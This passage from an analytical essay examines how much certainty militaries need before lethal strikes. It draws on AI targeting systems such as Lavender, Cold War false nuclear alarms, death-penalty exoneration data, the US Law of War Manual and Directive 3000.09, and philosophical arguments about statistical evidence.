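Waiting can endanger the people who wait. In the example, suppose that a pilot has to circle nearby and that the pilot's death would count for 20, the same as a wrong strike. If waiting raised the pilot's risk of death by 1.6 percentage points, that would cancel the whole advantage of waiting. If the aircraft has no crew and its loss counts for only 0.5, a 3 percent risk of losing it reduces the value of waiting by only 0.015, not counting the chance that the loss also ends the surveillance.

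Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 report on military AI for the Center for Naval Analyses, calls for "tactical patience". Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that this means letting an uncrewed machine move closer to find out whether a threat is real, and accepting that the enemy may destroy it. A crew that fears for its life has a strong reason to fire first, which doesn't apply when only a replaceable drone is at risk.

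Moving the drone closer helps most when a better view can settle the question, such as by showing that a suspected rocket launcher is a drainpipe. It helps less with the delivery driver, because a sharper picture of the van doesn't reveal the driver's loyalties. Moving closer can also alert a real target and make it more likely to escape. The drone's low price doesn't matter if the suspected attack threatens somebody else.

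### When inaction is irreversible too

That last case leads to the best objection to waiting, that failing to act can be just as final. An air defence crew that waits too long loses the chance to intercept a missile. In terms of the example, the risk of escape is 100 percent, so waiting is worth nothing. The OECD likewise notes that a decision's costs and benefits may both be irreversible.

The objection can hold even when escape is unlikely, if the target is about to do great harm. In the example, with the same 20 percent risk of escape, striking at once becomes better than waiting if the benefit of a correct strike rises from 1 to more than about 2.4. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the target poses no immediate danger and the army could find him again, as with a junior fighter asleep at home.

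According to Brookings, the U.S. Army's manual for Patriot batteries now lets crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. Crews usually engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode because there is so little time. That is reasonable if the software labels the target correctly. In 2003, however, it labelled a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, and a Patriot crew shot the jet down. The same mistake today would put the jet in a category that crews usually engage automatically.

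### False warnings of nuclear attack

The arguments for waiting and for acting conflict most when a country receives a warning of nuclear attack. It cannot recall a nuclear missile after launch, but if it waits, it may lose its means of retaliating. During the Cold War, a missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could have arrived sooner.

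Real attacks were extremely rare compared with alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 on which officers conferred about a possible threat to North America. None was an attack. Even if the chance of a surprise attack had been 1 percent a year, only about one in 10,000 such alarms would have been real.

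On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack from a computer test appeared on the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assessed warnings. It showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles from submarines. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. The satellites that detect heat from missile engines were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles. Brown wrote that officers took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

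The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a failed computer chip, which replaced some zeros in NORAD's routine messages with twos. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later, 200. Officers called NORAD, which had detected nothing, but the bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

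Ending the alert took much longer than recognising the error. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the timeline from declassified documents. NORAD gave the all-clear about three minutes after the first false reading and judged the information false 12 minutes later. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a higher-level conference anyway, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater accept the explanation that the officer called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 paper concludes that this explanation is too generous and that officers tended to follow their checklists even when they distrusted the data.

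One of these alarms came close to reaching the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call in the night reporting an attack by about 250 missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates this to November 1979. But Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so a call in the night fits 3 June 1980 better.

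The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because a sensor itself was wrong. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over an American missile base reflected sunlight into a new Soviet satellite, which registered it as flames from missile engines. The system reported first one launch and eventually five. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, treated the alarm as false because he reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites. According to Physics Today, the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. Forden estimates that the incident lasted less than ten minutes.

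### Why the sensors have to be independent

In June 1980, several command posts displayed an attack, but the displays were not independent evidence because all the false numbers came through NORAD's faulty equipment. Officers could reject the false numbers because data from the satellites and some radars also reached the command posts directly. The five launches reported in 1983 were not independent evidence either, since the same alignment of sun, clouds and satellite could produce all of them.

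Hart and Goldwater call the use of two physically different kinds of sensor a critical feature of the American system. Satellites detect heat, whereas radars track solid objects, so sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm from a satellite but not from a radar. After 1983, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from another angle, which ensured that at least one satellite would always be free of reflections.

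Waiting for the second sensor takes time, however. Forden and colleagues write that Soviet radars gave up to 15 minutes' warning, and that the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. Waiting for the radars to confirm a satellite alarm could use up half the available time. Whether a country can accept that delay depends on whether its forces would survive a first strike. According to some accounts, Soviet commanders intended to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on their own territory. If so, they could wait for the radars.

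Starting the bombers' engines was an attempt to escape the same dilemma. It gave the aircraft a better chance of surviving a real attack, and crews could switch the engines off if the alarm was false. Hart and Goldwater considered it prudent. After the June alarms, however, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Even reversible steps carry some risk, because the other side may see them and mistake them for preparations to attack. When reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defense official could not rule it out.

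Hart and Goldwater deny that the United States came close to nuclear war in June 1980, while GAO, the congressional audit office, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These accounts can both be right. Nobody came near a decision to launch missiles, but on 6 June the same fault sent crews back to their bombers, three days after everyone had learned that the system was producing false attack warnings. Scott Sagan, a political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the outcome could have been worse if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

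The alarms support waiting when real attacks are very rare and an independent check takes only minutes. But all of them were false, so we cannot judge from them how well the same officers would have recognised a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem when they asked whether the command posts could have coped with an attack that began with stray and erroneous data.

### Acts that end the search for error

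Irreversible acts also lead people to stop looking for mistakes. Evidence for this comes from the American death penalty. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) covers 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004. Of these, 117, or 1.6 percent, were exonerated through legal proceedings that began by the end of 2004.

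The true share of innocent people must be higher than the share exonerated, because lawyers and courts search hardest for errors while a prisoner faces execution. Many prisoners leave death row when a court reduces their sentence to life imprisonment, and Gross and colleagues found that the rate of exoneration then falls to about an eighth of what it was. They therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. They counted each prisoner only for the years under threat of execution, and estimated how many exonerations there would have been if everyone had stayed under that threat indefinitely. They concluded that at least 4.1 percent were innocent, an estimate they consider conservative. That would be about 307 of the 7,482 people, compared with the 117 whom the courts had cleared.

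The estimate does not mean that 4 percent of the people executed were innocent. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Gross said that most of the undiscovered innocent defendants had received life sentences and were "then forgotten". Gross and colleagues also measured the fall in exonerations among prisoners who were still alive. They write that the intensive search ends after an execution too, which is very plausible because the dead cannot appeal, but they did not measure this separately.

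Gross and colleagues also criticise Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia for putting the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027 percent. Scalia divided the known exonerations, nearly all in murder and rape cases, by all felony convictions, most of which nobody had re-examined. An error rate calculated from military strike records has the same flaw if nobody investigated the strikes.

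Nearly all the death sentences followed a jury trial, and the prisoners usually had lawyers and repeated appeals. Even so, the exonerations since 1973 took ten years on average. A person on a target list has no trial, lawyer or appeal, and a strike kills the person with the most reason to prove the army wrong.

Keeping a suspect alive can also expose mistakes about other people. If soldiers questioned the delivery driver, they might learn about the route, check it with the employer, and find that the software had flagged several other drivers for the same reason. The comparison of 0.69 for waiting with 0.37 for striking leaves this out because it covers only one person. Finding a mistake in the first case is worth much more when the same mistake has put many people on a list.

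## Certainty standards in law and in rules for strikes

A commander deciding whether to strike or wait must also obey the law of armed conflict. Its main text on attacks is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many similar rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

### The doubt rule

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

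Neither article defines how much doubt is enough. If any doubt counted, the rule would forbid nearly every strike, so states have read it more narrowly. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, compare several versions in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt". Norway's military manual weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. A manual on air warfare by experts at Harvard allows an attack on a doubtful civilian object if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that it has become a military objective. A commander could interpret any of these standards as requiring a 70 percent or a 95 percent probability that the target is lawful.

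The rule also works only if someone notices the doubt. The building in Minab was a school, a kind of building Article 52 names, but a reviewer who checked only the old record had no reason to question it. Likewise, an officer who mistakes a low false positive rate for high precision will not doubt a list on which most names are wrong.

### The American change of position in 2023

Until 2023, the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual rejected any presumption of civilian status. It prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", but otherwise let commanders act on the information they had. Its reasons were that a presumption would require unrealistic certainty in combat and encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

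The Department of Defense reversed this position on 31 July 2023. Under its revised Law of War Manual, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A footnote adds that combat is not subject to complex rules of evidence like those in court. The revision also adds a subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to Articles of War's *2023 Law of War Manual Revision* (2023). The department said that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments.

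Nasu and Watts object that the new presumption is broader than the Protocol's rule because it applies from the start, not only once doubt arises. The broader version is easier to defend where targets are rare. If one adult in a thousand is a fighter, it is right to assume that anyone is a civilian before seeing any evidence about them. That assumption is a poor one for the crew of a tank in an enemy column, but the evidence there overcomes it immediately.

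A former legal adviser makes a more practical complaint in another post in the series, Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*. Doubt almost always exists in targeting, the adviser writes, and lawyers now have to apply a presumption without being able to say what degree of certainty overcomes it. The complaint is fair, but the old Manual had the same gap, since it did not say when information stopped being speculative.

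### Verifying each stage of a decision support system

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that this duty covers every stage at which a civilian could become a target by mistake, and not just the final human approval. Otherwise, careful work at one stage could be wasted at the next. Lawyers might establish that a factory is a military objective, for example, only for pilots to attack from so high up that they hit a similar civilian factory. For a system like Lavender, Israel's software for finding members of armed groups, the stages are:

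1. Deciding which classes of people the law allows the army to attack.
2. Choosing a method of classification, such as software or human analysts.
3. Choosing the features that will mark someone as a member of the class, and how closely a person must match them.
4. Classifying each person, including any human review.
5. Identifying and locating the person before the attack.

At the third stage, Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target from proxies that tend to accompany those features. If an army may attack people for carrying munitions for an armed group, seeing someone do so is direct evidence of such a feature. A uniform is usually an excellent proxy. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant is a weak proxy, which software may combine with many others.

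Wolf illustrates the choice of threshold with a hypothetical profile. A person who matches it perfectly is 99 percent likely to be a target, but only half of all targets match it perfectly, so the army may accept people who show 90 percent of the features. The lower threshold finds more targets but also flags more civilians, and Wolf leaves the commander to weigh one against the other.

Suppose there are 1,000 targets, so the strict version flags 500 of them and about five civilians. If the looser version adds 300 targets and 100 civilians, the whole list is still 88 percent correct, but each person added is only 75 percent likely to be a target. Article 50 concerns doubt about "a person", so an army cannot answer doubt about someone in the added group by citing the average for the whole list.

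The word "feasible" allows armies to consider a precaution's military drawbacks, which could include slower operations or missed targets. On Wolf's reading, they must take the precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs those drawbacks. Wolf notes that halving an error rate of two in ten brings a larger benefit than halving a rate of one in a hundred. This is true for lists of equal length, but halving the higher rate on a list of 100 names spares ten people, while halving the lower rate on a list of 100,000 spares 500. An army that considers only the error rate could wrongly conclude that a precaution is not worth taking.

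There are also error rates too high for military burdens to excuse. Wolf writes that using a system with an extremely high rate of errors that reviewers do not correct may amount to an indiscriminate attack. Wolf does not put a number on "extremely high", but lists measuring the error rate as the first precaution. That seems right, because an army that has not measured it cannot know what the other precautions would achieve.

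### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

American troops in Iraq in 2003 carried a short instruction card that required positive identification before firing. The card defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military target.

In 2013, President Obama set a stricter standard for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, which then included places such as Yemen and Somalia. The policy required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The first requirement protects people whom the military might mistake for the target, and the second also protects bystanders.

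| Policy for strikes outside war zones | Certainty that the target is present | Certainty that no civilians will be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near | Near |
| Trump, 2017 | Reasonable | Near, with exceptions |
| Biden, 2022 | Near | Near |

The New York Times reported that the 2017 rules made exceptions for some countries, where the military needed near certainty that women and children would not be harmed, but only reasonable certainty for adult men. Civilian men therefore had less protection because more fighters are men. All these policies depended on which places counted as war zones, and Biden's policy exempted strikes in self-defence.

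In February 2025, CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had relaxed Biden's limits and given commanders more freedom to choose whom to strike. In *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, Rose and Allam (2026) report that Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme against senior officers' advice. The military has killed hundreds of non-combatants since then, and the backlash may lead to the programme's partial restoration.

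None of these policies defined its terms with a number. The closest official figure is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence reports and equates "nearly certain" with a probability of 95 to 99 percent. Analysts use that scale to describe their judgements, not to authorise strikes. If commanders used it as their standard for strikes, 10 to 50 of every 1,000 people they struck could be the wrong person. If they were 95 percent certain on each of Obama's two points, and the two kinds of error were independent, about 10 percent of strikes would fail at least one of them.

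The US government reported that its 53 strikes outside areas of active hostilities in 2016, under the 2013 policy, killed between 431 and 441 combatants and one non-combatant. The government decided who counted as a combatant, so the non-combatant count excludes any mistakes about identity that it never discovered.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets no required probability either. The 2023 version, which President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update, calls for realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in a weapon. The weapon must work as expected against enemies who adapt, and its design must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further operator input, which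 is a form of abstention.

The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. A substantial change in the software, the intended targets or the operating environment requires a new review. The department also requires monitoring to identify when such changes call for more testing. This monitoring could catch a shift in the base rate if someone treats the share of real targets as part of the operating environment.

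The directive comes close to requiring a number in one provision, which makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Officials could therefore set a figure for a particular weapon. But a reliability figure from a test leaves out the base rate, so a commander could not learn from it how likely a particular target was to be real.

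Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against objects such as missiles are exempt from the senior review. So are semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security gives an example of how unclear the second exemption can be. An operator sends drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks that might have belonged to it, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected those targets.

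The directive also does not cover the CIA, which has carried out many American drone strikes, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out.

### Should the law set a number?

Supporters of flexibility argue that no single figure could suit every attack. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), defend a standard of reasonableness, which asks what a reasonable attacker would do in the same circumstances. A soldier under fire has seconds to decide and may die by waiting, while a planner may have weeks. A fixed threshold of 95 percent could be impossible for the soldier to meet and too lenient for the planner. Requiring 95 percent is also pointless if nobody can measure the probability to within 20 percentage points.

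*Law and Morality at War* (2017), by the legal scholar Adil Haque, ties the confidence an attacker needs to the risk that the attack imposes on civilians. On this approach, people who may be civilians bear the risk of a mistake, so even an attacker acting in good faith needs enough confidence to justify imposing that risk on them.

Both approaches allow the required certainty to vary, but they differ most clearly when a target is valuable and the evidence is weak. A flexible standard may allow a strike on someone who is only 50 percent likely to be a senior commander, on the grounds that a reasonable attacker would take the chance. Haque's approach bases the standard on the risk to the person in the house, which the suspect's rank does not reduce, but it leaves open how much confidence is enough.

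A program cannot apply "reasonable certainty" until somebody turns it into a probability threshold. Two units could truthfully report that they followed the same rule even if one set the threshold at 70 percent and the other at 95 percent. The first unit would be treating a wrong strike as 2.3 times as bad as a missed target, and the second as 19 times as bad.

A sensible compromise would be to judge split-second decisions by reasonableness and require a stated minimum level of certainty for planned strikes on individuals, where there is time to check. The minimum would have to apply to the least certain target on the list, and the army would have to show from investigated cases that its probabilities were calibrated. Otherwise, officers could meet the standard by raising their estimates.

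Another option is to respond to errors after they happen. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* borrows the idea of an "error budget" from software engineering, where teams stop releasing new features once failures exceed an agreed level. It proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the system in similar missions, an independent review and a public explanation. This would not require agreement on what "certainty" means, but it would take effect only after civilians had been harmed.

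### The argument from statistical evidence

Some philosophers and lawyers believe that even a very high probability can be the wrong kind of reason to harm someone. Their standard example, published by the American law professor Charles Nesson in 1979, involves 25 prisoners in a yard. Twenty-four of them kill a guard, while one breaks away and hides. A witness sees this from a distance but cannot tell the prisoners apart. If prosecutors charge one of the 25 at random, the probability that he is guilty is 96 percent.

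Applied to targeting, the argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence against the prisoner makes guilt 96 percent likely, which may be more than an eyewitness could provide.
2. It would still be wrong to convict the prisoner on that evidence alone.
3. A high probability is therefore not always enough to justify punishing someone.
4. Killing a person requires at least as good a justification as punishing one.
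5. A behavioural profile is evidence of the same kind, because it establishes only what share of the people who fit it are fighters.
6. A high probability from a profile alone therefore cannot justify killing someone who fits it.

Most people accept the second step, partly because the same evidence would convict all 25 prisoners, including the one known to be innocent. Explaining what is wrong with the evidence is harder. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that it lacks sensitivity. They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the person been innocent. This differs from the sensitivity of a targeting system, which is the share of targets it finds. An eyewitness who recognised a prisoner would probably not have named him if he had been hiding, but the figure of 24 out of 25 would be the same whichever prisoner was on trial.

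In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) applies a similar condition to soldiers, drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick. To know that someone is a civilian, a soldier must have a belief that would change if the person were not one. In one example, a soldier concludes that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. The conclusion is correct only by luck, because the organisation also treats fighters.

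Renée Jorgensen, writing as Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, examined a related question in *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions* (2021). Some people argue that higher crime rates in a demographic group partly excuse those who mistakenly use defensive force against its members. Jorgensen makes four objections:

- Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, and it is often unclear which rate applies.
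- Even a sound group statistic usually implies only a negligible probability that a given member is a threat.
- Relying on such statistics creates new costs, which probably cancel whatever justification they add.
- What other members of a group do is the wrong kind of fact to weaken a person's right not to be harmed.

The first objection clearly applies to the delivery driver in the invented district. The driver belongs to two groups, people whose phones are often near a member's phone and people who deliver parcels on that street. The first group might contain many fighters and the second almost none. The second objection is the problem of low base rates, which a good enough classifier could overcome. The fourth does not depend on accuracy, but it is stronger against using traits such as sex or ethnicity than against using chosen conduct.

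### The reply that all evidence is probabilistic

Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), defends generalisations by arguing that supposedly individual evidence relies on them too. We believe an eyewitness because people with a clear view are usually right. Technical evidence is also probabilistic. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, explains that facial recognition produces only a probability that two images show the same person, never a definite yes or no. A uniform, too, is only probabilistic evidence that its wearer is a combatant, so armies that had to reject all such evidence could not rely on uniforms either.

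The reply shows that the problem with the evidence in the yard cannot be that it is probabilistic, but it does not show that all evidence that makes guilt equally probable is equally good. Likelihood ratios help to distinguish the cases. All 25 prisoners were in the yard, so a killer was no more likely to be there than the innocent man, and the likelihood ratio for being there is 1. The 96 percent probability of guilt comes entirely from the base rate.

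When targets are rare, any given person is unlikely to be one. An army can then be 96 percent sure that someone is a fighter only if its evidence strongly separates fighters from everyone else, so the fifth step of the argument is too sweeping. The yard example fits a camp where 24 of 25 people are fighters better than it fits a search of a whole district.

But a feature can separate fighters from civilians in general and still fail for a particular civilian. Repeated trips past a member's house are rare among non-members, so they have a high likelihood ratio across the district. The delivery driver would have made the same trips without any connection to the group, so the trips are not sensitive evidence in the driver's case.

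The fourth step can also be disputed, because courts punish people for what they have done, while armies mostly kill to prevent future harm. Suppose the 25 prisoners rush at a second guard, who knows that 24 of them are dragging the other along against his will. Many people would accept that the guard may shoot, although the evidence against each prisoner is no better than before. This example weakens the argument in emergencies, but it does much less to justify bombing a suspected junior fighter who is asleep at home.

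### Striking an unidentified person who fits a profile

The United States has carried out "signature strikes", in which it attacks people because their behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing their names. Attacking someone without knowing their name is not in itself unlawful, since soldiers rarely know whom they are shooting at. If a drone crew sees people firing a mortar at a village, that conduct makes them lawful targets, and the crew needs no profile.

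Suppose instead that the crew sees six people loading long crates into a truck at night, and that 95 of the last 100 groups who did this were fighters. If all evidence is just probability, a commander with a 90 percent standard may strike. Someone who demands sensitive evidence will ask what the crew would see if these were smugglers or farmers avoiding the heat. If the crew would see the same crates and truck, watching the loading for longer will not help. Following the truck might, because farmers and fighters would probably drive to different places. The figure of 95 also needs checking, because it shows very little if the army killed most of the earlier groups and recorded the dead as fighters.

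A strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that a military can watch one person closely and still mistake him for an attacker. American forces expected an attacker in a white Toyota Corolla and followed such a car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. Analysts took his stops for a bomber's errands and his water containers for explosives. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. All the evidence concerned one man on one day, but an innocent aid worker's day would have looked the same to the analysts.

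Even extensive surveillance can be weak evidence that no civilians are present. In January 2015, an American drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had supported near certainty that no civilians were there. The captors kept the hostages hidden, so the surveillance would have looked much the same whether or not they were inside.

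American officials have since defended strikes made with even less information about the people targeted. In October 2025, after a briefing on attacks against boats suspected of carrying drugs, Representative Sara Jacobs said Pentagon officials had told lawmakers they did not need to positively identify the people on board. The boat's link to a group then has to justify killing everyone on it. This is close to Nesson's prison yard example, because a forced passenger or a hired deckhand could be on the same boat as the group's members.

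An army cannot always obtain sensitive evidence. Applied strictly, the requirement would rule out attacking any building that nobody can see inside, including one from which rockets are about to be launched. The requirement is most reasonable when the suspected target poses no immediate threat and the army knows what further observation would reveal an innocent explanation. In the case of the crates, that means following the truck before deciding whether to destroy it.
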